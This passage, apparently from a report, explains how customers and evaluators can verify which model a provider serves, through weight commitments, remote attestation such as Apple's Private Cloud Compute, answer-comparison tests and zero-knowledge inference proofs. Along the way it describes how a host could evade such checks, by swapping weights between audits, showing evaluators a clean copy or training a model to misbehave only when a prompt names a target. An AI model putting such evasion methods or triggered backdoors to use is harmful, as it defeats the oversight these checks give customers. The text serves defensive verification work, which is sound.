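| Weights | 8e41… | H(salt 1 ‖ hash of the list of weight files) |
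| Serving configuration | c07b… | H(salt 2 ‖ hash of the system prompt, filters, routing rules, inference software and settings) |
| Date | 1 September 2026 | The laboratory enters it, and the log's signed tree heads confirm it approximately |
| Evaluator's signature | 5fa2… | The evaluator signs the four fields above |

The configuration needs a salt because a system prompt may be short enough to guess. It has its own salt so that the laboratory can later reveal the configuration without opening the commitment to the weights. A laboratory that publishes its whole configuration can log a plain hash, which anyone can check against the published text.

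The evaluator's signature should mean that the evaluator computed the commitments itself and tested that model in that configuration. The laboratory should also fix the weights before it sees the test questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a workflow in which the provider sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could first tune the model to the questions.

### How an evaluator could expose a swap

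The evaluator does not need a copy of the weights to detect a later change.

1. In September the evaluator hashes the weights on the laboratory's servers and gets b91d…. For a model of about two terabytes this might take half an hour, judging by the timings of Meiklejohn and colleagues.
2. The laboratory reveals salt 1. The evaluator combines it with b91d…, gets 8e41…, and signs the entry after its tests. It keeps the salt and the hash, which take up 64 bytes.
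3. In March the evaluator returns, picks a server that is answering customers as lab-model-7.2, and hashes its weights. This time it gets 27f0….
4. It combines 27f0… with salt 1, and the result is not 8e41…. The laboratory can't produce a different salt that makes the new weights fit.
5. The evaluator publishes the salt and both hashes. Anyone can now confirm that the log entry committed the laboratory to b91d….

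The public can verify what the laboratory committed to in September, but it must trust the evaluator about what the server held in March. The laboratory might claim that the evaluator hashed the wrong machine. A laboratory engineer and the evaluator could prevent this dispute by both signing each measurement when they make it. Their contract should also allow the evaluator to publish the salt after a mismatch, because publishing it ends the commitment's secrecy, though the weights stay hidden.

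A mismatch can have an innocent cause. If the laboratory moves the model to another manufacturer's chips, it may store the weights in a different format, which changes the hash. The entry should therefore list a commitment for each format, and the evaluator should repeat the conversion to check that both formats come from the same model.

### What the developer could still do unseen

A laboratory could serve the altered weights between visits, for example from October to February, and restore the originals before the evaluator returns in March. Visits would probably be rare, because outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of a company's work, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes.

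The laboratory also controls the machines. Its software could give the evaluator's program a clean copy of the weights from disk while the processor uses different weights to answer customers. The laboratory could also run separate servers for the ministry and leave them off the list from which the evaluator chooses. The ministry's answers would still arrive under the name lab-model-7.2, and the log would contain a genuine entry for that name.

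Even while serving the right weights, the laboratory could change something that the configuration hash does not cover. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey cited a report by Willison that one company's published system prompt left out its model's tool descriptions. If a hash covered only that published text, the company could rewrite a tool description, or change the documents a search tool returns, without making a new log entry. To detect such a change, or the use of separate servers for one customer, the ministry would need evidence from the particular machine that answered its request.

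## Attested serving: matching a running server to a logged release

In remote attestation, a server's processor signs a statement about the software the machine has loaded, using a key that the server's owner cannot extract. The customer's program checks the statement before it sends anything. Apple uses remote attestation for some AI features on iPhones and Macs, together with a public log of the software its servers run.

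### How a server shows what it has loaded

Suppose the ministry wants to send a case file to a server that runs a language model. In a common design, attestation takes six steps:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key inside each processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The processor can sign with the secret key but has no function for revealing it.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the program that runs the model. A protected register in the chip combines these hashes into one value, called the measurement.
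3. The ministry's program sends the server a long random number, called a challenge.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the challenge, and a public encryption key whose secret half stays inside the protected part of the machine.
5. The ministry's program checks the signature and the certificate, looks for its own challenge in the statement, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
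6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the case file so that only the holder of the secret half can read it.

Software can add a hash to the register but cannot overwrite it. If the register holds m and a program adds the hash x, the new value is H(m ‖ x). For a server that loads firmware, an operating system and an inference program, with hashes f, s and p, the measurement is

H(H(H(0 ‖ f) ‖ s) ‖ p)

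where 0 is the register's starting value. An altered operating system could lie about which inference program it started. But the firmware recorded the hash of that operating system before running it, so the measurement would still be wrong.

| What a dishonest host tries | Why the ministry's program refuses |
|---|---|
| It runs an altered inference program | The measurement differs from the expected value |
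| It replays a statement that an honest server signed last month | The statement contains an old challenge |
| It imitates the processor in software | It has no key with the chip maker's certificate |
| It forwards an honest server's statement but substitutes its own encryption key | The signed statement contains the honest server's key |

The last check matters most for a customer who doubts which model is answering. Only the attested server can read the request, so the host can't quietly pass it to a cheaper model on another machine.

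The program runs in a trusted execution environment so that an administrator can't change it after it is measured at startup. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, which describes an AI company's service for business customers, explains that the processor encrypts the memory of an entire virtual machine and isolates it from the cloud operator. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, these environments also disable debugging features that would let somebody monitor or alter the program. GPUs need the same protection and their own attestation because the prompts and weights pass through their memory. Cloud companies call GPUs with these features confidential GPUs.

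### Where the expected value comes from

The comparison in step 5 is reliable only if the expected value is. If the ministry takes that value from the host's website, a dishonest host can alter the inference program and publish the altered program's measurement as the expected value.

A transparency log solves much of this problem. The developer logs the measurement of every release, and the ministry's program accepts a server only if its measurement is in the log. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025), a talk by the founder of a company that sells similar technology, describes the log as a link between reviewers and customers who never meet. Reviewers study the published software in their own time, and a customer's program later finds the hash of that software in a live server's statement.

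### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that proofreading a text happened on the device, while summarising an email went to Apple's servers. Apple does not tell users which requests leave the device, and users cannot restrict the system to local models.

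Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers built on Apple chips. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. Administrators have no remote login, and the server is designed to delete a user's data once it has sent the answer. Each restart replaces the server's storage keys with new random ones, which makes any data left on the disk unreadable.

Apple promised to record the measurements of all code that runs on these servers in an append-only log and to publish the software of every production release. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. This check is automatic, whereas a Pixel owner has to connect the phone to a computer and run Google's check by hand.

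Suppose a government orders Apple to run software that copies one journalist's requests. If Apple leaves the software out of the log, the journalist's phone will not send it anything. If Apple logs it, outsiders can see the new release and eventually examine the software. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the files. Until then, outsiders would see only a hash, and the altered software could already be collecting data.

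In October 2024 Apple released the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a sufficiently recent Mac can use it to list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download a release and start it in a virtual machine. Apple also published the source code of selected components, and it offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

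Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the client software and confirmed that it follows Apple's published protocol, including the check on the server's attestation. But they could not rebuild the software from source, because Apple publishes only part of it. The compiled files are also hard to read because they lack the original function names.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that Apple's running service differed from its published code. Each request carries a token that shows the device may use the system, and the source includes code to check the token's signature. When they overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still answered. The flaw did not let outsiders in, since a request also needs a second valid token, but it shows that reading the source can mislead a reviewer. The running software may contain the check but have a setting that switches it off, which is another reason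 to log settings too.

### Does Apple's log cover the weights?

Apple's explicit promise concerns code, and its 2024 announcement mentions "model assets" once, saying they have the same protection against tampering as the code on each server. That protection stops an intruder from altering the weights on a server, but it does not let outsiders detect when Apple itself installs different ones.

Apple's security guide has a chapter on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that control a server's behaviour after it starts, according to a contents list recorded in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents. If the weights are among these assets, Apple could change them between software releases, and users could detect the change only if the attestation also covered each asset's hash. The chapter title does not show whether the assets include the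 weights or whether the attestation covers their hashes. Researchers who run a release on their own Mac use demonstration models, so they do not examine the production weights.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), the security company's review of Apple's announcement, pointed to attacks that swap the weights as the model loads and leave the software unchanged. It also relayed cryptographer Matthew Green's concern that Apple had not made clear which machine-learning code it would release.

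Dittmar and colleagues needed to know whether the model changed while they tested it between December 2025 and March 2026, especially because Apple had announced a new one in January. They repeated some earlier requests and got the same answers. This was reasonable evidence that the model hadn't changed, but a small change to the weights could have left those answers the same.

They also scored the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Using the same prompting method as Apple had in 2024, they got lower scores than Apple. They thought differences in the test's setup were the most likely cause, but could not rule out that Apple serves a slightly different model from the one it had tested. As with Meta's leaderboard score for Maverick, tying the scores to the hash of the served weights would resolve the doubt.

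### Keeping particular users from being singled out

An attacker who has broken into one server would want to route the ministry's requests to it. Apple tries to prevent this through non-targetability, which means nobody can steer a chosen user to a compromised server.

Apple removes the user's identity before a request reaches the load balancer, the program that chooses servers. Each request carries a token showing that the device is entitled to use the service, but not who owns the device. Mortensen compares these tokens to arcade coins, which work no matter who bought them. The request also passes through a relay run by another company, which can see the device's internet address but not the request's contents. The load balancer then offers a small group of servers without any information about whose request it is.

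Suppose there are 1,000 servers, one of them compromised, and the device encrypts each request for 20 chosen at random. The compromised server can read a given request with a probability of 20/1,000, or 2%. If the ministry sends 100 requests, the probability that it can read at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

So the attacker will probably get something from a regular user, but can't choose which request, and can't tell that it came from the ministry unless the text reveals this.

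Several details weaken the separation. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a December 2025 LessWrong essay, the relay's operators could identify users if they cooperated with Apple, and Apple's fraud checks attach eight bits of undisclosed information to a user's tokens. Eight bits can separate users into 256 groups, which is too few to identify one person among millions but enough to narrow a search. Dittmar and colleagues found that the server handling a request can link it to others from the same device, because each single-use token contains a value computed from a longer-lived token. Apple gives the necessary data only to that server, which limits the harm.

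Non-targetability also makes it harder for a company to give one customer an altered model. If the system can't identify requests from the ministry, it can't route them to altered weights. The company would have to give everyone the altered model and train it to misbehave only when a prompt mentions, say, the ministry's name. That is riskier because many more people could discover the change.

### Apple's software on Google's computers

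The weakest point in Apple's original design was that Apple both ran the servers and made the chips that attested to them, so it could have issued itself certificates for fake chips. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar system on widely available hardware, calls the guarantees "questionable" for this reason.

In June 2026 Apple began to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes machines with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip called Titan. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must trace back to at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who stole only one vendor's keys could not pass off a false machine as genuine. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every machine in the system, so nobody can add an unlisted one unnoticed.

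The arrangement spreads trust more widely than the original did, because Google runs the machines, Apple approves the software, and attestations from several companies' chips have to agree. It helps less against a government with power over all of them, since Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are American. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), asked what would happen if Google received a government demand that Apple would have fought in court. Attestation partly addresses this, because Google could not change the software without changing the measurement, but Google could still try to attack the hardware in its own buildings.

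Apple said it would add the protections gradually during a summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. It promised to publish all the software, as it does for its own data centres. Google Cloud's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* adds that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the protected environment, so outsiders can inspect that software.

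### Meta, Google and services on confidential GPUs

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to let WhatsApp users summarise messages on its servers without Meta reading them. Mortensen considers the approach essentially the same as Apple's. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own chips. Smaller companies, such as Prem, sell AI services on confidential GPUs. These services differ most in how much outsiders can examine.

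| Service | What outsiders can examine | Whether they can rebuild the software |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The log, the software of each release and some source code | No |
| Meta's Private Processing | Two detailed audit reports | Not fully, as of December 2025 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | A summary of one audit, as of December 2025 | No, because Google had published no source code |
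| Prem's service | The attestation of its processors and GPUs | Not yet |

Trail of Bits, which audited Meta's system, rated the lack of reproducible builds a serious flaw, because one changed instruction in one program could add a backdoor. Prem's *platform status* describes reproducibility as the main gap in its service and its top priority.

The same audit showed that small omissions can undo attestation. Meta's servers did not include a fresh challenge from the user in their signed statements, so an attacker who physically extracted a server's key could have reused an old statement indefinitely to impersonate the server. Meta has fixed this. Trail of Bits also found that a malicious server could give each user a different encryption key for the relay system and then recognise users by their keys. Apple avoids this problem by publishing the keys in its transparency log, where everyone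 can see that they received the same one.

Apple has proposed its own scale for grading such services, described in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 relies on the operator's policies. Level 1 requires auditable servers with a measured startup, level 2 adds public verification and non-targetability, and level 3 adds defences against tampering in the hardware supply chain. Apple rates itself at the top. All four levels grade how well a service protects user data, so a highly rated service could still change its model without telling anyone.

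### Proving which weights are running

With an open-weight model, the service's attested software can hash the weights as they load and include the hash in the signed statement. A customer compares that hash with the one in the developer's signed manifest. If a host advertised the full Maverick but loaded a quantized copy, the hashes would not match.

A closed laboratory could do something similar with a salted commitment:

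1. The laboratory logs the commitment c, and an independent evaluator signs the entry after testing the model.
2. A loading program, whose source is public and which anyone can rebuild, reads the weights and the salt inside the trusted execution environment. It computes c, and the server includes c in its signed statement.
3. The ministry's program looks for c in the log and checks the evaluator's signature.
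4. If it finds both, the program sends the case file.

The ministry would repeat this check with every new connection, so the laboratory couldn't swap the weights between an evaluator's visits. The server would only need to hash the weights when it loads them. But somebody has to read the loading program, because a dishonest version could hash one model and serve another. The laboratory would also have to set this up separately for each manufacturer's chips because their security designs differ, as *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1 points out.

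Current products tend to attest the server to the model's owner rather than to the customer. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, part of a guide to running models on protected hardware, describes keeping the weights encrypted until the server passes attestation and receives the key. This protects a laboratory that runs its model in somebody else's data centre. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider decides which measurements to approve, and the customer is not trusted with the weights or the model's internals. The customer can learn that the provider approved the server, but must trust the provider about which model it approved. The design could be extended to let the customer check the model too if the attested evidence included the commitment.

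### TRACE and the Weight Custody Manifest

Two attempts to standardise this evidence appeared in 2026, both from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing. One is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open format for signed records of what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) did and on what machine. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute supported its development, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August.

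TRACE mostly combines existing work from internet standards bodies. RFC 9711 supplies the format for the signed claims, and RFC 9334 defines who produces the evidence, who checks it and who relies on the result. A draft standard called SCITT describes how to put the records in a transparency log. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a record covers the machine's protected environment, the software, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. The record would identify the model only if it also included a hash of the weights.

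Infosecurity Magazine reported nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software in its first ten weeks. Downloads are weak evidence of use, because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly. The magazine also corrected its report, which had named CoSAI, the industry group behind a guide to signing models, as the host of the technical work. OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation later removed every mention of the group from their statements.

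In September OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, which lets a developer specify the conditions under which a customer's server may decrypt the developer's model. A key broker sends the server a single-use challenge. The server returns a statement that combines the challenge with the server's measurement and an encryption key, and the broker releases the model's key only if everything meets the developer's conditions. An OPAQUE executive said it "protects the model from the customer", so it mainly serves developers worried about theft. A ministry could benefit indirectly if laboratories became more willing to let it run closed models on its own machines.

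The standard was still a developer preview, and its public tests show little about real hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that all 91 tests passed, but they used synthetic certificates and skipped the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration ran the broker and the server as one ordinary program with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, and that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. Those results are encouraging, but tests by somebody else would be stronger evidence, since OPAQUE stands to gain if customers start to demand attested hardware.

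### Who can still cheat

Customers who rely on attestation have to trust the chip maker, because it issues the certificates and outsiders can seldom inspect its designs. A maker that kept copies of the secret keys, or that a government forced to certify a false chip, could produce statements that pass every check. Apple's requirement of two independent vendors makes this harder. InfoQ overstates the protection when it describes Apple's system on Google Cloud as "cryptographic proof that no operator, including Google, can access inference data". The cryptography proves that a certain key signed a certain measurement, but whether the operator can reach the data depends on the hardware working as its makers intended.

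The operator also has physical access to the machines. Researchers have published physical attacks on trusted execution environments from several chip makers, some using inexpensive equipment. Signatures made with an extracted key look the same as the processor's own, as Help Net Security notes about the Weight Custody Manifest. NVIDIA says its protection does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks".

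This limit matters more for model identity than for theft by strangers, because the suspect may be the company that owns the data centre. Apple takes detailed images of the components before it seals each server, checks the machine again on delivery, and has an outside observer monitor the process. The essay on LessWrong adds that Apple rescans a sample of its servers once they are in use. A government that could compel Apple's staff might find it harder to compel the observer, especially one who answered to somebody in another country.

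Lastly, a chip that works correctly can measure software that nobody outside the company understands. A server running SolarWinds' backdoored update would have correctly attested the update's hash. Outsiders who can't rebuild the software have to reverse-engineer the compiled files, and Dittmar and colleagues needed specialised tools and unusual access to do that for one part of Apple's system. Customers of a service without attested hardware can examine only the model's answers.

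## Checking which model produced an answer

For each token of an answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Another model computes different probabilities, and even a quantized copy of the same model computes slightly different ones. The answers therefore contain some evidence of which model wrote them, but a checker needs a reference fixed beforehand, such as a copy of the weights or a published commitment.

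### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A tester who has downloaded an open-weight model can put the same prompts many times to that copy and to a commercial host, then compare the two sets of answers. Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit". The released model answers "apple" 60% of the time, and a host's quantized copy does so 50% of the time. With ten answers from each, the tester could easily get six apples from both. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest host, the tester needs about

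n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

answers from each side.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) compared whole texts and pooled the results over many prompts to get more information from each answer. Their test checks whether the host's texts resemble the reference copy's texts as closely as the texts in each set resemble one another. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate across the alterations they tried was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag one or two of 31 endpoints serving the released weights, so most of these differences were probably real, though the test does not identify their cause.

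Occasional swaps are much harder to find. If the host uses its quantized copy for only 1% of requests, the share of apples falls from 60% to 59.9%, and the formula requires about 3.8 million answers from each side. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) also concludes that tests based only on text are weak against subtle or random substitution. A provider may also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the right model.

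With a closed model, the tester has no reference copy and can only compare the service's answers with earlier ones. The tester could log a hash of the saved answers, but the comparison would work only while the prompts stayed secret.

### Recomputing an answer

A party that holds the weights can check a particular answer by running the model on the prompt and answer together and testing whether it would have produced each token. This is faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them at once. The checker needs the hash of the released weights, so that both sides agree on the model, and a host-signed record of the prompt, answer, settings and random seed.

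Even an honest host may fail an exact comparison, because the order of additions changes the last digits of the result. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, the host may pick one and the checker the other, and every later token can then differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025), from the company Thinking Machines Lab, measured the effect by putting one question to a large open-weight model 1,000 times with the random choices switched off. The model gave 80 different answers. The main cause was that servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group, which depends on traffic, changes the order of additions. With routines that give the same result for any group size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the routines made a test job with a smaller model about 60% slower.

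Most hosts have not accepted that trade-off, so a checker has to tolerate some mismatches, which a dishonest host can exploit. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compared the 16-bit version of a model with two 8-bit copies on ordinary text. The copies' most likely next token matched the original's at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions. A rule that allowed mismatches at up to one token in 15 would accept both copies.

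Comparing the numbers computed inside the network is a sharper test than comparing tokens. *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, has the host store a compact fingerprint of these numbers. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, the fingerprint hardly changes when the numbers change slightly, so ordinary rounding differences pass the check. It takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for an answer of 1,024 tokens. In the published tests, it detected every altered model, prompt and precision without a false alarm, even when the host and the checker used different types of GPU. These results cover only the alterations tested, and a host that knows the check's tolerance could look for a change that stays within it.

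The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which works with the company LambdaClass, describes a related protocol called CommitLLM. The host serves an open-weight model on its GPUs as usual and makes a cryptographic commitment to its work, and an auditor later checks the work. The centre presents this as a compromise between statistical tests, which a host can fool, and full cryptographic proofs, which the centre thinks require too much computation for real services.

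Customers of a closed model cannot recompute its answers because they don't have the weights, the full context or the seed, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. An evaluator with access to the weights would have to do it for them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to do this without leaking the weights. Devices on the network would record what the servers send and receive, and computers with no outside connection would rerun a random sample of the recorded work. Customers would still have to trust the evaluator's report.

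### How a proof replaces the copy

With provable inference, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights once, then sends an answer with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. The checker needs neither the weights nor an evaluator.

Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and does the following:

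1. Multiply the second matrix by (1, 10), which gives (65, 87).
2. Multiply the first matrix by (65, 87), which gives (239, 543).
3. Multiply the claimed product by (1, 10). This also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes.

If the provider had claimed 23 instead of 22, the last step would have given 249 instead of 239. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million.

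The provider must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that the checker would use 1 and 10, it could change 19 and 22 to 29 and 21 and still pass. In practice the provider first commits to all its intermediate results, and a hash of those commitments supplies the random numbers. Anyone can later check the proof without exchanging messages with the provider.

In a closed model the first matrix is secret, so the checker can't do the second step. Instead, the provider states the result and proves that the committed matrix gives it. The commitment prevents the provider from choosing a different matrix to suit the question. The whole proof must also be zero-knowledge to keep the weights secret.

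Producing these proofs has been very slow. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured a system called zkGPT on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the same machine took to generate them. *zkComposer* was up to 6.84 times faster because it divided the model into parts, proved them at the same time and linked them through commitments to the numbers that pass between them. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) also divides the model, proving it layer by layer, because a single proof for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, would have to satisfy over a billion equations.

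Researchers have also tried to avoid zero-knowledge proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds its checks on methods that let servers compute on data they cannot read. One of its protocols was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system on a single pass through a model with 7 billion weights. That protocol's guarantee is weaker, however. The paper shows that the protocol resists many attacks but does not claim the same protection as a zero-knowledge proof.

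### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from a model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists researchers from EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the company StarkWare among FlashProve's makers. It describes the method as a zkSNARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The test model was a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick published by a third party.

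A provider and its customer would use FlashProve in this way:

1. The provider converts the model to a version that computes only with whole numbers, and commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes.
2. The customer downloads the commitment, which is 6.5 megabytes.
3. The provider answers a request and produces a proof for it, on a single GPU if it wishes.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

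According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU. One NVIDIA H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. It needs about 290 gigabytes of system memory in addition to its own 80 because the prover loads the weights one part at a time.

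Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. FlashProve proves only that active part and works only for models of this type.

FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. A company called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but has not published its code.

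The proofs still take much more computation than ordinary use of a model. Help Net Security reports a GPU-time overhead of about 72 times across Anthropic's runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline was vLLM, a common program for serving models, on eight H100s. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that the comparison covers only prompt processing. Generating an answer usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead on a whole conversation is probably smaller.

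Anthropic used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to show that the protocol accepts valid proofs, rejects false ones except with negligible probability, and keeps the weights secret. A reference verifier written in Lean accepts only statements that these theorems cover. The faster verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Anthropic also warns that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so people still have to compare them by hand.

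FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and the time a provider takes to produce a proof could reveal something about the weights. The code is an unmaintained research artifact, according to its repository, and Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve for Claude.

### The whole-number version is a different model

FlashProve generates proofs for a version of Maverick that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result. Ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies. Ticong reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary floating-point serving matched the top choices of the whole-number version at every position.

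This is unsurprising given Solberg's measurements, in which the two versions' top choices differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If mismatches were independent, a 100-token answer would match completely with probability at most 0.932^100, or less than one in 1,000. A provider that wants to pass an exact check therefore has to serve its customers the whole-number version.

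FlashProve also has a looser rule that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. This lets more honest answers pass, but it would also make it easier for a substitute model to pass if it often agrees with the committed one. Under the default rule, a proof covers only the one token that follows the 1,024-token window. A customer who wants the whole answer checked has to use the looser rule, and Anthropic's researchers found no measurable difference in speed.

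Neither rule checks that the provider made its random choices fairly. A provider can also cut an answer short, and the proof will still be valid for the shorter answer. This could matter to a ministry if the missing sentence qualifies a case summary.

### Sable and FlashProve-Next

Solberg's Sable closes those gaps. Its proof covers every token of the answer, the rule for stopping and any random choices. The random choices come from a seed the customer helps set, so the provider cannot keep drawing until it gets an answer it likes. The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights. On one GPU, Sable proved a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents, and it can handle 16,384 tokens. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens on Solberg's own whole-number serving software.

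To work quickly, Sable keeps only the remainder of each number after dividing by a fixed prime of about two billion. Without a further check, a provider could cheat by replacing a number with another that has the same remainder. If the divisor were 100, for example, the provider could swap 130 for 30. Solberg therefore had Sable also prove that every number stays within limits that make such swaps impossible.

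Sable's main drawback is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and by Solberg's estimate about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, or an auditor whom the developer trusts with that information. The proofs are also large. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 134.8 mebibytes (about 141 megabytes), although a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

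Sable also loses some accuracy. Its whole-number version gave the same top token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. It scored 81.8% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit model, and 88.0% on school mathematics, compared with 88.6%. These losses are small enough for many uses, but evaluators should test the version that the provider will prove, not only the 16-bit model.

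Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's software unchanged. The servers keep using floating-point numbers while a background program records their work. After the answer is finished, the program proves random samples of the calculation and checks that each result lies within the rounding error expected of a single operation. The commitment also covers the hidden system prompt, so a secret change like the one made to Grok would cause a mismatch. In Song's measurements, honest servers passed all 1.85 million checks on the blocks of multiplications that make up most of the work.

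Because the system checks only a sample of the calculation, at its default settings it is certain to accept an answer in which the provider replaced just under half of the tokens. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that cut costs by sending requests to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the calculation wrong. The threshold is much too loose to catch political tampering, where removing one "not" can be enough. Song acknowledges that FlashProve-Next does not protect against small changes to the text.

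Detecting cheating takes more samples when less of the work is wrong. The provider can keep generating proofs until the random selection misses its cheating, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. If half the work is wrong, each sample has a one-half probability of missing it, and 105 samples all miss it with a probability of 2^−105. Over 2^64 attempts, the provider's chance of success is at most 2^−41. Three parts of the proof need 105 samples each, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to 10% wrong work raises the total to 2,073 samples and takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

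| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider has to serve | A whole-number version | A whole-number version | Its ordinary model |
| What one proof covers | One token, or all tokens under a looser rule | All tokens, random choices and the stopping point | Random samples of the work |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No | Intended, but not fully proved |
| Largest full demonstration | 400 billion weights | About 32 billion weights | 0.6 billion weights |

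FlashProve-Next is the least established of these systems. Song, an independent researcher, released it within weeks of FlashProve. The proof for the 0.6-billion-weight model took 450 seconds of GPU time, and a test with a 30-billion-weight model covered a narrower claim and left the weights public. If others can confirm the results, its approach is still the most practical for current services, because few companies are likely to replace their serving software to get a proof.

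### Proving one answer in a thousand

A provider does not have to prove every answer if it cannot predict which ones the customers will ask about. Suppose it proves a random 1 in 1,000 answers with FlashProve. At 72 to 94 times the GPU time of processing the text, this adds

72/1,000 = 7.2% to 94/1,000 = 9.4%

to the GPU time for prompts. For a service that handles a million requests of 1,024 tokens a day, a single H100 would finish the 1,000 proofs in about 2.6 hours.

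Now suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers. If it gives N answers, 0.01 × N are false, and each false answer escapes selection with a probability of 0.999. The chance of selecting at least one is

1 − 0.999^(0.01 × N)

| Answers given | False answers | Proofs requested | Chance of selecting a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 63% |
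| 460,000 | 4,600 | 460 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

If customers request proofs for selected answers, a large service that used a different model for 1% of its answers would probably be asked within a day for a proof it could not produce. The provider has to sign each answer before it learns which ones the customers have selected. Otherwise it could cheat only on the rest, or replace a selected answer with an honest one. The customers also have to count a missing proof as a failure.

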